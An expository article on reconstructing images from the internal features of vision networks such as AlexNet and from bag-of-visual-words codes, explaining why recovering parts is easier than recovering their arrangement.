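# Reconstructing images from the internal features of deep neural networks, and why assembling the features is harder than recovering them

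## Features, inversion, and the difference between finding parts and placing them

Feature inversion is the reconstruction of an image from the numbers that a neural network computed from it. An image classifier, a network that names the object in a photograph, works in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones below it. A feature is one of those numbers, or a group of them, that responds to a visual pattern such as an edge or an eye. All the features of one layer for one image form a code. Researchers reconstruct images from codes mostly to find out what a network keeps of a picture and what it drops. Inversion also matters in practice because some devices send features to a server instead of photographs, and anyone who can invert the features gets something close to the photographs. Most work on that setting treats inversion as an attack. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026),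 in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, treat it as a capability for recovering pictures that people can view and ordinary vision software can analyse.

Reconstructions often contain recognisable eyes, beaks and wheels that don't form a coherent bird or car. The errors are in the arrangement, which includes the positions, sizes and number of the parts, and which part belongs to which object. A jumbled picture can't establish on its own that the network represents only the parts and not their arrangement, for reasons that depend on how the code is produced.

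### How AlexNet computes features

Much of the early work on inversion used AlexNet, the classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 60 million weights in total. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

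A convolutional layer applies small filters, which in AlexNet's first layer are blocks of weights covering 11×11 pixels in three colours. The network lays a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Then it slides the filter four pixels along and repeats. A 227×227 image has room for (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction, so one filter produces a 55×55 grid of responses, called a channel. The layer's 96 filters produce 96 channels. Because the weights are the same at every position, a pattern on the left of the image and the same pattern on the right give the same response in different cells of the channel, so the cell shows the pattern's approximate position.

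The network applies max pooling after the first, second and fifth convolutions. It takes a 3×3 window of cells, keeps only the largest response, and moves the window two cells along. This shrinks the grid, and the output does not record exactly which cell held the largest response. For these steps, the table gives grid sizes from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015) and receptive fields from *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014).

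| Stage | Grid | Channels or units | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 55×55 | 96 | 11 |
| Pooling | 27×27 | 96 | 19 |
| Convolution 2 | 27×27 | 256 | 51 |
| Pooling | 13×13 | 256 | 67 |
| Convolution 3 | 13×13 | 384 | 99 |
| Convolution 4 | 13×13 | 384 | 131 |
| Convolution 5 | 13×13 | 256 | 163 |
| Pooling | 6×6 | 256 | 195 |
| Fully connected 1 | none | 4,096 | whole image |
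| Fully connected 2 | none | 4,096 | whole image |
| Fully connected 3 | none | 1,000 | whole image |

The receptive field of a feature is the region of the image that can affect it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) shows that each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the step sizes of all the layers below. In AlexNet the first convolution covers 11 pixels, the pooling after it adds 2×4 = 8, the second convolution adds 4×8 = 32, and the later layers bring the total to 195. A cell in the final 6×6 grid can therefore depend on most of the picture, and its neighbour, 32 pixels along, on nearly the same region. The grid is a better guide to position than this overlap suggests, because the pixels near the centre of each field have the most influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* found that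 this influence falls off like a bell curve and that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one.

The channels respond to different features at different depths. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* describes a progression from edges and simple textures, through more complex patterns, to objects and parts of objects in the last convolutional layers.

In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below. The first of AlexNet's three fully connected layers has 6×6×256 = 9,216 inputs and 4,096 units, with a separate weight for each input to each unit. That makes about 38 million weights, well over half the network's total. The layer's output is a plain list of numbers with no grid. The last layer outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes.

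A feature is invariant to a change in the image if the change does not affect the feature's value. Classifiers need a good deal of invariance because they have to recognize a flamingo anywhere in a photograph and in any light. Invariance also makes inversion hard, because any property of the image that doesn't affect the features can't be recovered from them.

### SIFT and HOG

Before trained networks became standard, engineers designed features by hand. A local descriptor summarises one small patch of an image, and the two best known are SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). Both start from the gradient at each pixel, which is the direction and strength of the change in brightness. They sort the gradients by direction, into 8 bins for SIFT and 18 for HOG, and count them within small square cells. Then they group the cells into blocks, 4×4 for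 SIFT and 2×2 for HOG, and rescale each block to a standard strength. A SIFT descriptor therefore has 4×4×8 = 128 numbers. These record the direction of the edges in each part of the patch, but not the absolute brightness or the exact position of an edge within its cell.

Neither HOG nor SIFT descriptors contain the position of the patch in the image. HOG and dense SIFT compute descriptors on a regular grid, so each descriptor's place in the grid gives the position. The original SIFT selects scattered patches and stores each patch's coordinates, scale and orientation alongside its 128-number descriptor. Discarding the coordinates leaves a list of parts with no record of how they were arranged.

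### Matching a code and exciting a unit

Inversion starts from the code of a real image. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, write Φ(x) for the code of an image x and Φ₀ for the code they want to match. In outline, they look for the image that minimises

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where the fraction measures the mismatch between the codes, R(x) is a penalty on unnatural-looking images, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The search begins with random noise. At each step the computer works out how a small change to every pixel would alter the total, and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers it. Dosovitskiy and Brox take another route and train a decoder, a second network that turns codes into images in a single pass.

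Any image that produces a given code is a pre-image of it, and there are usually many. *Readout Representation* (2025) therefore defines the result of inversion as the set of all inputs whose features come closest to the target. The original photograph belongs to that set, so inversion has the great advantage of a true answer to compare the result with. Dosovitskiy and Brox measure the pixel-by-pixel distance between the rebuilt image and the original, while Mahendran and Vedaldi measure the distance between the two images' codes, because they want to find pictures that look different but share a code. A low error by the second measure doesn't show whether the bird's head is in the right place.

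The same method, applied to hand-designed descriptors of 100 ImageNet photographs, gave an error of 9.4% for dense SIFT and 36.6% for HOG. The gap came mostly from how HOG sorts gradients into bins. When HOG used SIFT's smoother sorting, its error fell to 11.6%, although the SIFT reconstructions still showed much more detail. Both descriptors are laid out as a grid, so the difficulty was not in placing the parts.

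Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible, again starting from noise. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) lists several possible targets: one unit at one position, a whole channel, or the score of a class. The result suggests what the unit responds to. Because there is no original image to compare it with, researchers can judge the arrangement only by its global coherence, that is, whether the parts form a plausible whole as well as plausible patches.

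Both searches need an image prior, which is any assumption about what images look like that a method adds to the features. Olah and colleagues report that without one, activation maximisation produces noise and meaningless fine-grained patterns that strongly excite the unit. Mahendran and Vedaldi's main prior, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and penalises large ones. Other weak priors require the image to still work after a small shift or rotation. A strong prior can be a generator, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, which limits the search to pictures it can produce. Strong priors give by far the best-looking results, but Olah and colleagues warn that they make it unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior.

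### An eye, a beak and four positions

A toy network shows how a code can keep information about the parts of a picture but lose their positions. The input image has four positions (top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right), and each holds an eye, a beak or nothing. An eye detector outputs 5 at a position with an eye and 0 elsewhere, and a beak detector does the same for beaks. The network then pools each detector's outputs over all four positions, so the code for the picture is two numbers, one for eyes and one for beaks.

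| Picture | Eye responses | Beak responses | Max-pooled code | Sum-pooled code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye top left, beak bottom right | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 5 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| The same two parts swapped | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| A second eye, top right | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 5 | (5, 5) | (10, 5) |

Under max pooling, all three pictures have the same code. Of the 81 ways to fill the four positions, 50 contain at least one eye and at least one beak. All 50 have the code (5, 5), so an inversion method could return any of them and match the code perfectly.

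Sum pooling adds the responses instead of taking the largest. It keeps the number of parts, so only 12 pictures now share the code (5, 5), but it records no more about their positions than max pooling does. In activation maximisation, every additional eye raises the eye score by 5, so the best possible image has four eyes and no beak. Under max pooling, adding or removing extra eyes doesn't change the score. *Learned Features* uses a channel objective that is exactly the sum case, because it adds up a channel's responses over every position. Olah and colleagues also used a channel objective for most of their pictures. With that objective, a picture crammed with eyes is the correct solution. Images synthesised for a whole class also tend to repeat fragments, but the explanation is less direct because the score passes through the fully connected layers.

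AlexNet never pools over the whole picture. It stops at a 6×6 grid and hands that to a layer with a separate weight for every cell. In the toy network such a unit would have eight weights, one for each detector at each position. Set the weight to 1 for an eye at top left, to 1 for a beak at bottom right, and to −1 for everything else. The first picture in the table then scores 10. The swapped one scores −10, which the network replaces with 0, and the one with the extra eye scores 5. Set all eight weights to 1 and the scores become 10, 10 and 15, which is sum pooling again. A fully connected layer can keep positions or lose them, and its weights decide which. If AlexNet loses them there, training caused the loss. (The layer does have fewer outputs than inputs, so something may have to go, but nothing in the wiring singles out position.)

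The training data give some reason to expect the network to lose information about position. They included shifted and mirrored copies of each photograph under the same label, which favours weights that treat the copies alike. But the shifts spanned only 32 pixels, one cell of the final grid, and moved the whole picture at once. They therefore encourage the network to ignore small changes in where the bird is in the picture but, apart from left-right mirroring, not where the beak is on the bird.

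Pooling over the whole grid doesn't guarantee that position disappears. The argument so far assumes that detectors respond identically everywhere, but real detectors don't quite do that. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) found that commonly used networks encode a surprising amount of information about absolute position. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) traced this to zero padding, the border of zeros that many networks add around a layer's input. A filter that overlaps the border gives a different response, and later layers can build on the difference. In an experiment in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), an image patch was placed in one cell of a grid, and a network that averaged each channel into a single number was trained to identify the cell. With zero padding, it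 was right every time. This would be like giving the toy network two eye detectors, one of which works only near the top edge.

### Why a reconstruction comes out jumbled

Inverting the code of a bird photograph might produce a beak floating above three scattered eyes. The code may not contain the arrangement, as with the max-pooled (5, 5), in which case no method can recover it from the code alone. One can test for this without inverting anything, by rearranging the parts of the original photograph, computing the code again, and checking whether it changes.

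It is also possible that the code holds the arrangement but the search fails to find it. The mismatch between codes has more than one local minimum, so the search can settle on an image that no small change improves, although a much better one exists elsewhere. Max pooling makes this worse. Only the position with the largest response affects the pooled number, so an eye tends to grow wherever the initial noise looked most like one. To check for such failures, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted each of 24 photographs from 24 different random starts and looked at the spread of the errors. A wide spread would have meant that some runs got stuck. The check can miss failures, though, since runs that all end at the same moderate error may all have missed the same better image. Success by another method on the same code is stronger evidence that the search failed, and Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder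 did recover rough object positions from AlexNet layers where the pixel search had lost them.

A code can also narrow down the arrangement of parts without fully determining it. If the toy network max-pools each detector over the top row and the bottom row separately, the code has four numbers instead of two. A picture with an eye above and a beak below now shares its code with eight others, so nine pictures fit, down from 50. The code fixes the vertical order, but not the horizontal positions or whether a part appears once or twice in its row. A search from noise will return one of the nine, largely by chance. A decoder trained to minimise squared error instead approximates the average of all the natural images that fit the code, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image. If the only ones of the nine found in nature were the four with a single eye and a single beak, all equally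 common, that average would show a half-strength eye in both top positions and a half-strength beak in both bottom ones. The same missing information can therefore produce a sharp but jumbled image with a search and a blurred one with a decoder.

When several arrangements fit the code, the reconstruction depends on the prior, which may be too weak to distinguish between them. Total variation compares each pixel only with its neighbours, so moving a beak from below the eyes to above them, against the same plain background, does not change the penalty. A generator trained on photographs would favour the beak's usual position, but that position would come from the generator rather than the code.

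These explanations can all apply to the same image, so looking at the result is not enough to separate them. For any rebuilt or synthesised image, we need to ask what the method recovered, whether it put the parts in the right places, and whether the arrangement came from the features or from something the method added. For inversion, we can check the placement against the original photograph. For activation maximisation, we can only check whether the image is globally coherent, which is a weaker test.

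*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) takes the quality of a reconstruction as a direct measure of how much information the features preserve. That seems safe for details no prior could guess, such as a bird standing left of centre in a particular photograph. It is much less safe for typical details. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG and SIFT features from greyscale versions of photographs and trained decoders to produce colour images from them. The decoders quite often got the colours right, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees, though the features contained no colour information. Similarly, a decoder trained on enough images of birds could put a beak in the right place even if the features didn't record its position.

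## Rebuilding an image from a list of patches without their positions

A bag of visual words lists which kinds of small patch occur in a photograph and how many there are of each, but not where they are. In 2014 it was still the standard code for image search and recognition. In *Image Reconstruction from Bag-of-Visual-Words*, Kato and Harada (2014) rebuilt photographs from this code using two separate steps, one to work out where the patches go and one to turn each entry in the list back into an image patch. A pixel search or a decoder does both at once, so a bad result could come from either. Separating the steps makes it possible to supply the correct positions and see how much the result improves. The extended version (2015) added human judges and several applications.

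### From a photograph to 169 words

Kato and Harada shrink each photograph to 128×128 pixels and slide a 32×32 window over it, 8 pixels at a time. The window fits in (128 − 32)/8 + 1 = 13 positions in each direction, so a photograph gives 169 patches, and each patch shares three quarters of its area with the next. They compute a SIFT descriptor for every patch and replace it with the nearest of 8,192 visual words, which are typical descriptors found by clustering the descriptors of many images. Then they count how often each word occurs and discard everything else. The code is a list of 8,192 counts that add up to 169, so almost all of them are zero. This is the same sum pooling as in the toy network, with 8,192 detectors instead of two.

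Anyone inverting the code is assumed to know the dictionary, the image size and the grid. All patches have the same size and orientation, so the only missing geometry is which word belongs in which cell. If all the words are different, there are 169! possible layouts, or about 4×10^304. Repeated words reduce this number, because swapping two copies of the same word doesn't change the layout.

### What the patches give when their positions are known

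Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez (2011), in *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors*, had already rebuilt photographs from SIFT descriptors that came with their coordinates, sizes, orientations and shapes. For each descriptor, they found the closest match among 6.8 million descriptors from 1,491 holiday photographs. They copied the matching patch, stretched it to fit the original descriptor's shape and pasted it at the given coordinates. They pasted large patches before small ones, adjusting the colours to hide the seams. Buildings and text came out well, but people and vegetation came out less well, and photographs with fewer than 100 descriptors came out badly.

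The database supplied the appearance of each patch but not its position. Reducing it from 1,491 photographs to 52 and then to 12 removed detail from the reconstructed images and added artefacts. Adding photographs of the same scene improved the results only slightly.

Kato and Harada ran a similar test on their own code by leaving every word in its original cell. They turned each word into a patch with HOGgles, an earlier method for visualising descriptors, and added the overlapping patches together. The pictures were grey, because SIFT ignores colour, and somewhat blurred, but they were recognisable, even when the dictionary shrank from 8,192 words to 128. Recovering the patches is therefore fairly easy here, even from very crude descriptions.

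### Scoring a layout

Without the positions, the task resembles a jigsaw puzzle with no picture on the box. People solve those by checking whether neighbouring pieces fit and by knowing that sky usually goes at the top, and Kato and Harada turned both habits into costs. Write x_ik = 1 if word i sits in cell k, and 0 otherwise, with one word per cell. The total cost of a layout is

E(x) = λ Σ Cᵃ_ijkl x_ik x_jl + (1 − λ) Σ Cᵖ_ik x_ik

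where Cᵃ is the cost of having words i and j in cells k and l, Cᵖ is the cost of having word i in cell k, and λ sets the balance between them. (The paper's main formula has the two weights the other way round. Its experiments, and a second version of the formula later in the paper, use λ as it stands here.)

Kato and Harada estimate both costs from a million ImageNet photographs. For the position cost, they count how often each word occurs in each cell, turn the counts into proportions and take the negative logarithm, so that rare placements have a high cost. For the adjacency cost, they count which words occur at each displacement from a given word, up to three cells away in any direction. Suppose that one in ten of the words directly below an eye is a beak, but only one in a thousand of those directly above it. The adjacency cost is then −ln(0.1) = 2.3 for a beak below the eye and 6.9 for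 a beak above it. Every count starts at one, so a pair that never occurs in the database has a high but finite cost.

A million photographs contain 156 million pairs of horizontal neighbours, 156 in each photograph. A dictionary of 8,192 words allows 67 million different pairs, so each possible pair appears only a little over twice on average. Common words take up far more than their share of these appearances, so many pairs that fit must get the same score as pairs that don't.

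The adjacency cost considers the 48 neighbours within three cells, or 24 pixels, of a patch. Because patches are 32 pixels wide, each neighbour shares some pixels with the central patch, so the cost largely checks whether two patches could overlap. No term in the formula involves more than two words, so a chair with too many legs has a low cost as long as each pair of words is plausible.

### An assignment problem, and what its hardness means

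Finding the cheapest layout is a quadratic assignment problem. The classic version, as Hou, Nguyen and Toh (2026), in *QUADS*, set it out, places facilities at locations so that the total of flow times distance is as small as possible. In the general version, every pair of placements has its own cost, and one minimises Σ c_ijkl x_ik x_jl. The adjacency term already has this form. The position term involves only one word at a time, but the entries of x always add up to N = 169, so multiplying the term by that sum and dividing by N leaves it unchanged. The whole objective then fits the general version with

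c_ijkl = λ Cᵃ_ijkl + (1 − λ) Cᵖ_ik / N

(The paper prints N² in place of N, which would make the position term 169 times too weak.)

The quadratic assignment problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. No known algorithm solves all cases in time that grows at most as a power of N, and none can exist unless P = NP. Hou and colleagues add that even finding a solution whose objective value is guaranteed to be within a fixed multiple of the minimum is NP-hard.

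All of this concerns the worst case. Kato and Harada wrote that exact solutions are impossible for more than about 30 items, which was roughly the practical limit at the time. But difficulty evidently depends on more than size. Hou and colleagues have since solved a standard benchmark with 40 facilities in under five minutes, using 16 processor cores and two graphics processors, while another with 35 remains unsolved.

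The same point applies to jigsaw puzzles. Cho, Avidan and Freeman (2010), in *A probabilistic image jigsaw puzzle solver*, note that a puzzle is NP-complete when the matching between pieces is unreliable, but that a simple greedy method solves it quickly when the matching is accurate. By 2013 a genetic algorithm could assemble puzzles of more than 20,000 square pieces. So NP-hardness doesn't explain why a particular photograph comes out jumbled. An exact solver might not fix it either, because the best-scoring layout is the one most typical of the database, which may not be the original.

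### The search and its results

Kato and Harada's search combines a genetic algorithm with hill climbing. It starts from 100 random layouts and improves each one by hill climbing, which tries every swap of two words, makes the swap that lowers the cost most, and repeats until no swap helps. The genetic algorithm then combines two randomly chosen layouts into a new one, which is also improved by hill climbing. If the new layout has a lower cost than the worst of the current ones, it replaces one of them. Usually it replaces the worst, but one time in five it replaces a member of the most similar pair, which keeps some variety. The search stops when the best and worst layouts have almost the same cost.

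They tested it on 101 photographs, one from each class of the Caltech 101 collection, and compared it with weaker searches. One of these, simulated annealing, also accepts some swaps that worsen the arrangement's score, to escape dead ends.

| Search | Words in the right cell | Neighbour pairs right | Final cost | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layout | 1.4% | 1.6% | 956.9 | under 0.001 |
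| Hill climbing | 3.6% | 32.7% | 740.9 | 0.1 |
| Simulated annealing | 6.4% | 41.9% | 704.5 | 4.2 |
| Genetic algorithm with hill climbing | 25.9% | 54.1% | 683.3 | 51 |

(The random layout beats the 1 in 169, or 0.6%, that one would expect with all words different, because copies of a word are interchangeable.)

The full method puts about 44 of the 169 words in the right cell, which is far better than chance but still leaves most of them misplaced. Hill climbing alone gets a third of the neighbour pairs right but almost no positions, so it builds correct fragments in the wrong places. Even the best search gets twice as many neighbour pairs right as positions, which suggests that whole pieces of the object have shifted. The pixel correlation between the rebuilt image and the original is consistent with this, rising from 0.41 to 0.54 when one image can be shifted by up to 8 pixels before they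 are compared.

Some of the remaining errors may come from the search. Going from simulated annealing to the genetic algorithm lowers the cost by only 3% but quadruples the number of words in the right cell, so layouts with similar costs can differ greatly. Kato and Harada don't report the cost of the true layout, so we can't tell whether the search or the cost function needs fixing. If that cost were below 683.3, the search would have missed a better layout. If it were above, the cost function would be wrong, because it would rate an incorrect layout as better than the true one.

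People judged the results more favorably than these scores might suggest. Kato and Harada asked a hundred people which of three pictures looked most like the original, and their own received 87.4% of the votes, but the two alternatives were weak. One came from HOGgles, trained here to convert the counts directly into an image, and was badly blurred. The other was the photograph with the most similar counts in a collection of a million, and it usually showed something else entirely. The vote shows that the method beats these two and that its pictures often look like the right object, but not that the layout is mostly correct.

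The best reconstructions were of simple objects on plain backgrounds, and the worst were of complicated shapes and textures. Kato and Harada think this is because the descriptors hold too little information about complicated shapes. That may be part of the reason, but in the examples they show, the same descriptors gave recognisable pictures whenever the positions were known.

The size of the dictionary had a much larger effect on placing the patches than on drawing them. When the positions were given, 128 words were enough. Without them, the pictures were fine with 2,048 words or more, but with 512 the shapes began to break up and one chair vanished. The words in a small dictionary are coarse, so each one fits next to too many others, even though it still gives a usable patch.

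An image is harder to rebuild from a bag of patches than from a grid, even when the two codes have practically the same capacity. There are about 2^1,187 different bags of 169 words from a dictionary of 8,192, and 128^169 = 2^1,183 ways to fill a 13×13 grid from a dictionary of 128, although photographs use only a small part of either code. The grid's patches are cruder, but pasting them at their known positions gives a recognisable picture, while the bag's finer patches need a long search that still gets most of the positions wrong.

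### Better pieces make an easier puzzle

A puzzle of this size can be solvable. Zhai, Jaitly and colleagues (2022), in *Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy*, cut ImageNet photographs into 196 patches and gave them to a transformer, a network that compares all its inputs with one another, without saying where any patch came from. After training, it predicted the positions almost perfectly on photographs it had not seen. This puzzle had more pieces than Kato and Harada's, and they didn't overlap, both of which make it harder. But the transformer received the actual pixels, which carry more detail than a visual word chosen from 8,192, and it could consider all the patches together instead of two at a time.

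Puzzles with damaged pieces give some idea of how much each advantage helps. *The Missing GAP* (Shahar, Elkin and Ben-Shahar, 2026) made puzzles from museum images, with pieces shaped like eroded archaeological fragments. The original edges are gone, so matching pieces along their boundaries no longer works. *GlobalPuzzle* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two classical edge-matching solvers placed 4.1% and 11.1% of the pieces correctly on the 25-piece versions of these puzzles, where guessing would give 4%. The solver introduced in *GlobalPuzzle* also uses a genetic algorithm, but it scores each candidate with a network that evaluates the whole assembled picture. It placed 48.7% of the pieces correctly and completed 19.4% of the puzzles. With random numbers in place of the network's scores, it placed only 9.6% of the pieces correctly.

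Visual words, like eroded fragments, have no edges to match, and Kato and Harada had no score for the whole picture. Their patches did overlap, unlike eroded fragments, so the percentages aren't comparable. A modern scoring network would probably improve on their 25.9% using the same counts, but it's unclear how much of that improvement would come from information in the counts.

### The counts or the database?

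Kato and Harada conclude from their pictures that a bag of visual words may retain much of the spatial information that people thought it lost. This can't be literally true, since shuffling the 169 words leaves the counts unchanged. But hardly any of the shuffled layouts could come from a real image, because neighbouring patches share most of their pixels and wouldn't match where they overlap. The list therefore restricts the layout, as the pieces of a jigsaw do. One still needs a database to learn which words fit together, but it provides knowledge about overlapping patches more than about what the world looks like.

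The position cost uses no information about the photograph being reconstructed, only where each word tends to occur in other photographs. Kato and Harada varied λ to see what each cost contributes. Without the position cost, the pictures had clear contours but corrupted shapes, and without the adjacency cost, they had faint shapes too blurred to identify. Every measure was best at λ = 0.8, even the share of correct neighbour pairs, which one might have expected to peak when only adjacency counted. One possible reason is that fragments built near their usual places are more likely to meet and join.

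Cho and colleagues measured more directly what typical layouts can contribute. They sorted the patches of 15,000 photographs into 200 kinds and fitted a linear formula that predicts a 24×18 version of a photograph from only the number of patches of each kind. The predictions were roughly right surprisingly often, with something bright at the top and darker objects below. Cho and colleagues attribute this to regularities in photographs, since many blue patches probably mean a sky, and skies are at the top. When the blue patches were snow, the formula still predicted sky.

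The prediction was also a weak guide to individual patches. Ranking all 432 patches of a photograph by how well each suited a given cell placed the correct one 151st on average, compared with about 216th for a random ranking. Using the prediction to solve the puzzle from actual pixels got nearly 55% of neighbours right, but left a tower and a road too far to one side. Photographs have a typical top and bottom but much less of a typical left and right, so a database can't help much with sideways position. Fixing a few patches in their correct cells worked far better, and adding the predicted image after that made the results worse on average.

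Kato and Harada used the same million photographs throughout, so their experiments don't show how the layouts would change with a smaller or different database. A good test would be to reconstruct photographs with unusual layouts, such as one with a low-hanging lamp. If the method put the lamp at the ceiling, the position would have come from the database, and if it put the lamp in its true place, the fit between the words would have outweighed the usual position of lamps in the database.

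One of their applications comes close to such a test. They trained linear classifiers on the counts, found the bag of words that each classifier scored highest, and arranged the words with the same search. They did this five times per classifier and kept the clearest picture. The one for pizza shows a circle, and Kato and Harada take this to mean that the classifier strongly captures a circular shape. But the classifier receives only counts and would score the same words equally in any order. It may well give high scores to words with curved edges, but the search joined them into a circle, using costs learned from a million other photographs.

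## Inverting AlexNet by optimising pixels

AlexNet's codes keep a grid of positions until the fully connected layers, and only an experiment can show whether those layers preserve the arrangement. In 2014, Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the pixel search to every layer. They used only the network, the code and two mild assumptions about what images look like, whereas Kato and Harada used a database of patches.

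### The objective

In full, the search minimises

‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁ Σ |x_ij|⁶ + λ₂ Σ [(x_i,j+1 − x_ij)² + (x_i+1,j − x_ij)²]^(β/2)

Here x is the image's pixel values minus those of an average photograph, scaled so that x has a length of about 1. Multiplying x by σ, the average length of natural images, restores the usual brightness range before the image enters the network. For colour images, the penalties add up over the three colour channels.

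The first term measures the mismatch between the codes. At every layer, it is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image that produces no response.

The second term, called the α-norm with α = 6, stops the pixel values from growing without limit. AlexNet's normalisation steps divide out the overall strength of the responses, so raising the contrast of the whole image may hardly change the code. The sixth power keeps the penalty small for pixel values well within the normal range and makes it rise steeply beyond that range. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest a weight at which the term adds about 1 when most pixels are at 128, the edge of the normal range. At half that value the term adds only 1/64, and at double that value it adds 64, far more than any likely mismatch between the codes.

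The third term is total variation, the smoothness penalty. The standard version, with β = 1, produced isolated bright dots. AlexNet's first filters move four pixels at a time and max pooling then keeps only the largest responses, so the code depends heavily on some points in the image and much less on the points between them. With β = 1, a dot gives such a point the right value with the smallest penalty. A single pixel of brightness 1 on a background of 0 has a penalty of 3.4, and giving its four neighbours a brightness of 0.25 raises the penalty to 4.7. With β = 2, the same change lowers the penalty from 4 to 3, so the dots spread out and disappear.

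The price is a washed-out picture. Under β = 2, one sharp step from 0 to 1 costs ten times as much as a ramp of ten equal steps, so the search avoids crisp edges. (Strictly speaking, the term is no longer total variation, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out in their extended paper, but the name has stuck.)

### The search

Starting from noise, the search uses backpropagation to work out how the total would change with every pixel. This is the procedure that trains networks, except that here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The update is

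μ ← 0.9μ − η∇E, then x ← x + μ

where ∇E is the gradient of the total, η is the step size and μ is the momentum, a running sum of past gradients. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the steps grow to ten times their original size, and if it flips back and forth, successive gradients mostly cancel. After a few hundred steps, Mahendran and Vedaldi cut η to a tenth and continue until the image settles.

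The image the search produces depends on the noise it starts from, so Mahendran and Vedaldi run the search from several random starts and compare the results. If two images match the code equally well, anything that differs between them must be something the code doesn't determine.

### The errors, layer by layer

They inverted each layer for 100 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet had not seen in training. They measured the error by dividing the distance between the features of the original and rebuilt images by the average distance between the features of two of the 100 photographs. An error of 100% would therefore mean that the rebuilt image was as far from the original as a typical unrelated photograph. They tried three values of λ₂, the smoothness weight, and chose one for each layer partly by looking at the rebuilt images.

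| Layer | Error, weight 0.5 | Error, weight 5 | Error, weight 50 | Weight chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% | 0.5 |
| Convolution 2 | 12.4% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 0.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 14.5% | 14.4% | 25.6% | 5 |
| Convolution 4 | 14.9% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Convolution 5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% | 50 |
| Final pooling | 16.6% | 15.5% | 19.0% | 50 |
| Fully connected 1 | 12.4% | 14.2% | 18.6% | 50 |
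| Fully connected 2 | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% | 50 |
| Fully connected 3 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 50 |

With the chosen weights, the error rarely exceeds 20%. It does so at only four of the 20 stages they inverted, counting the pooling, normalisation and zeroing of negative values as separate stages. HOG, a far simpler descriptor, had an error of 28.1% by the same measure. (The 36.6% that the extended paper gives for HOG comes from a different way of scaling the error.)

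The last layer has the lowest error, 8.5%, because it has few numbers to match, and the low error doesn't show that this layer keeps the most information about the image. A 227×227 colour image has 154,587 pixel values. The first convolution produces 290,400 numbers, so the search has more numbers to match than pixel values to adjust. The last layer has 1,000 numbers, which leaves about 155 adjustable pixel values for each one, and a great many images can match them.

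### From photographs to scattered flamingos

The reconstructed images get steadily worse with depth, even where the error doesn't. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the first few layers are almost exactly invertible. They could recover a recognisable photograph from every convolutional layer, with its parts in the right places, but the photographs from deeper layers were blurrier.

To test how local these features are, Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted only the central 5×5 block of cells in a layer. The smoothness penalty flattens any part of the picture that doesn't affect the chosen features, so the detail that remains shows which pixels do. In some layers, these pixels covered a considerably smaller area than the theoretical receptive field, which helps explain why those layers preserve the image's layout.

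The reconstructions change at the fully connected layers, where they contain parts similar but not identical to those in the original, arranged in a new composition. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a photograph of a flamingo from the second fully connected layer and the last one, they got several copies of the bird and its parts, at different positions and sizes. Some recognisable elements survived even in the last layer's 1,000 numbers. An abstract pattern outside the ImageNet classes also kept its distinctive visual features in every layer's reconstruction.

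Inverting VGG-VD-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected ones, gives similar results. In the extended paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran each inversion from four random starts. Reconstructions from a late convolutional layer showed a spoonbill with its legs in slightly different positions each time. Those from the second fully connected layer showed multiple copies of the spoonbill at various positions and scales, and the same happened with a monkey. The monkey's eye was also about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches of an abstract painting were about 70% larger. The bird's pose therefore already varied slightly while the features still had a spatial grid, and the number and placement of birds varied once the grid was gone.

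### How much a close match proves

The flamingo pictures match the original's features closely but have the wrong arrangement, so a close match doesn't determine the arrangement. Mahendran and Vedaldi go further and conclude that the original image and a number of scrambled parts are equivalent at the deepest layers.

I would put less weight on that conclusion than on the pictures themselves, because the match was close but not exact. 

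Suppose a code has one number that differs by 10 between unrelated pictures, and another that changes by only 0.5 when the beak moves from below the eye to above it. A reconstruction with the beak on the wrong side of the eye then has an error of about 5%, even though the code records the beak's position. The error is 8.5% at the last layer and 17.1% at the one before it, so reconstructions from either layer could contain mistakes of this kind.

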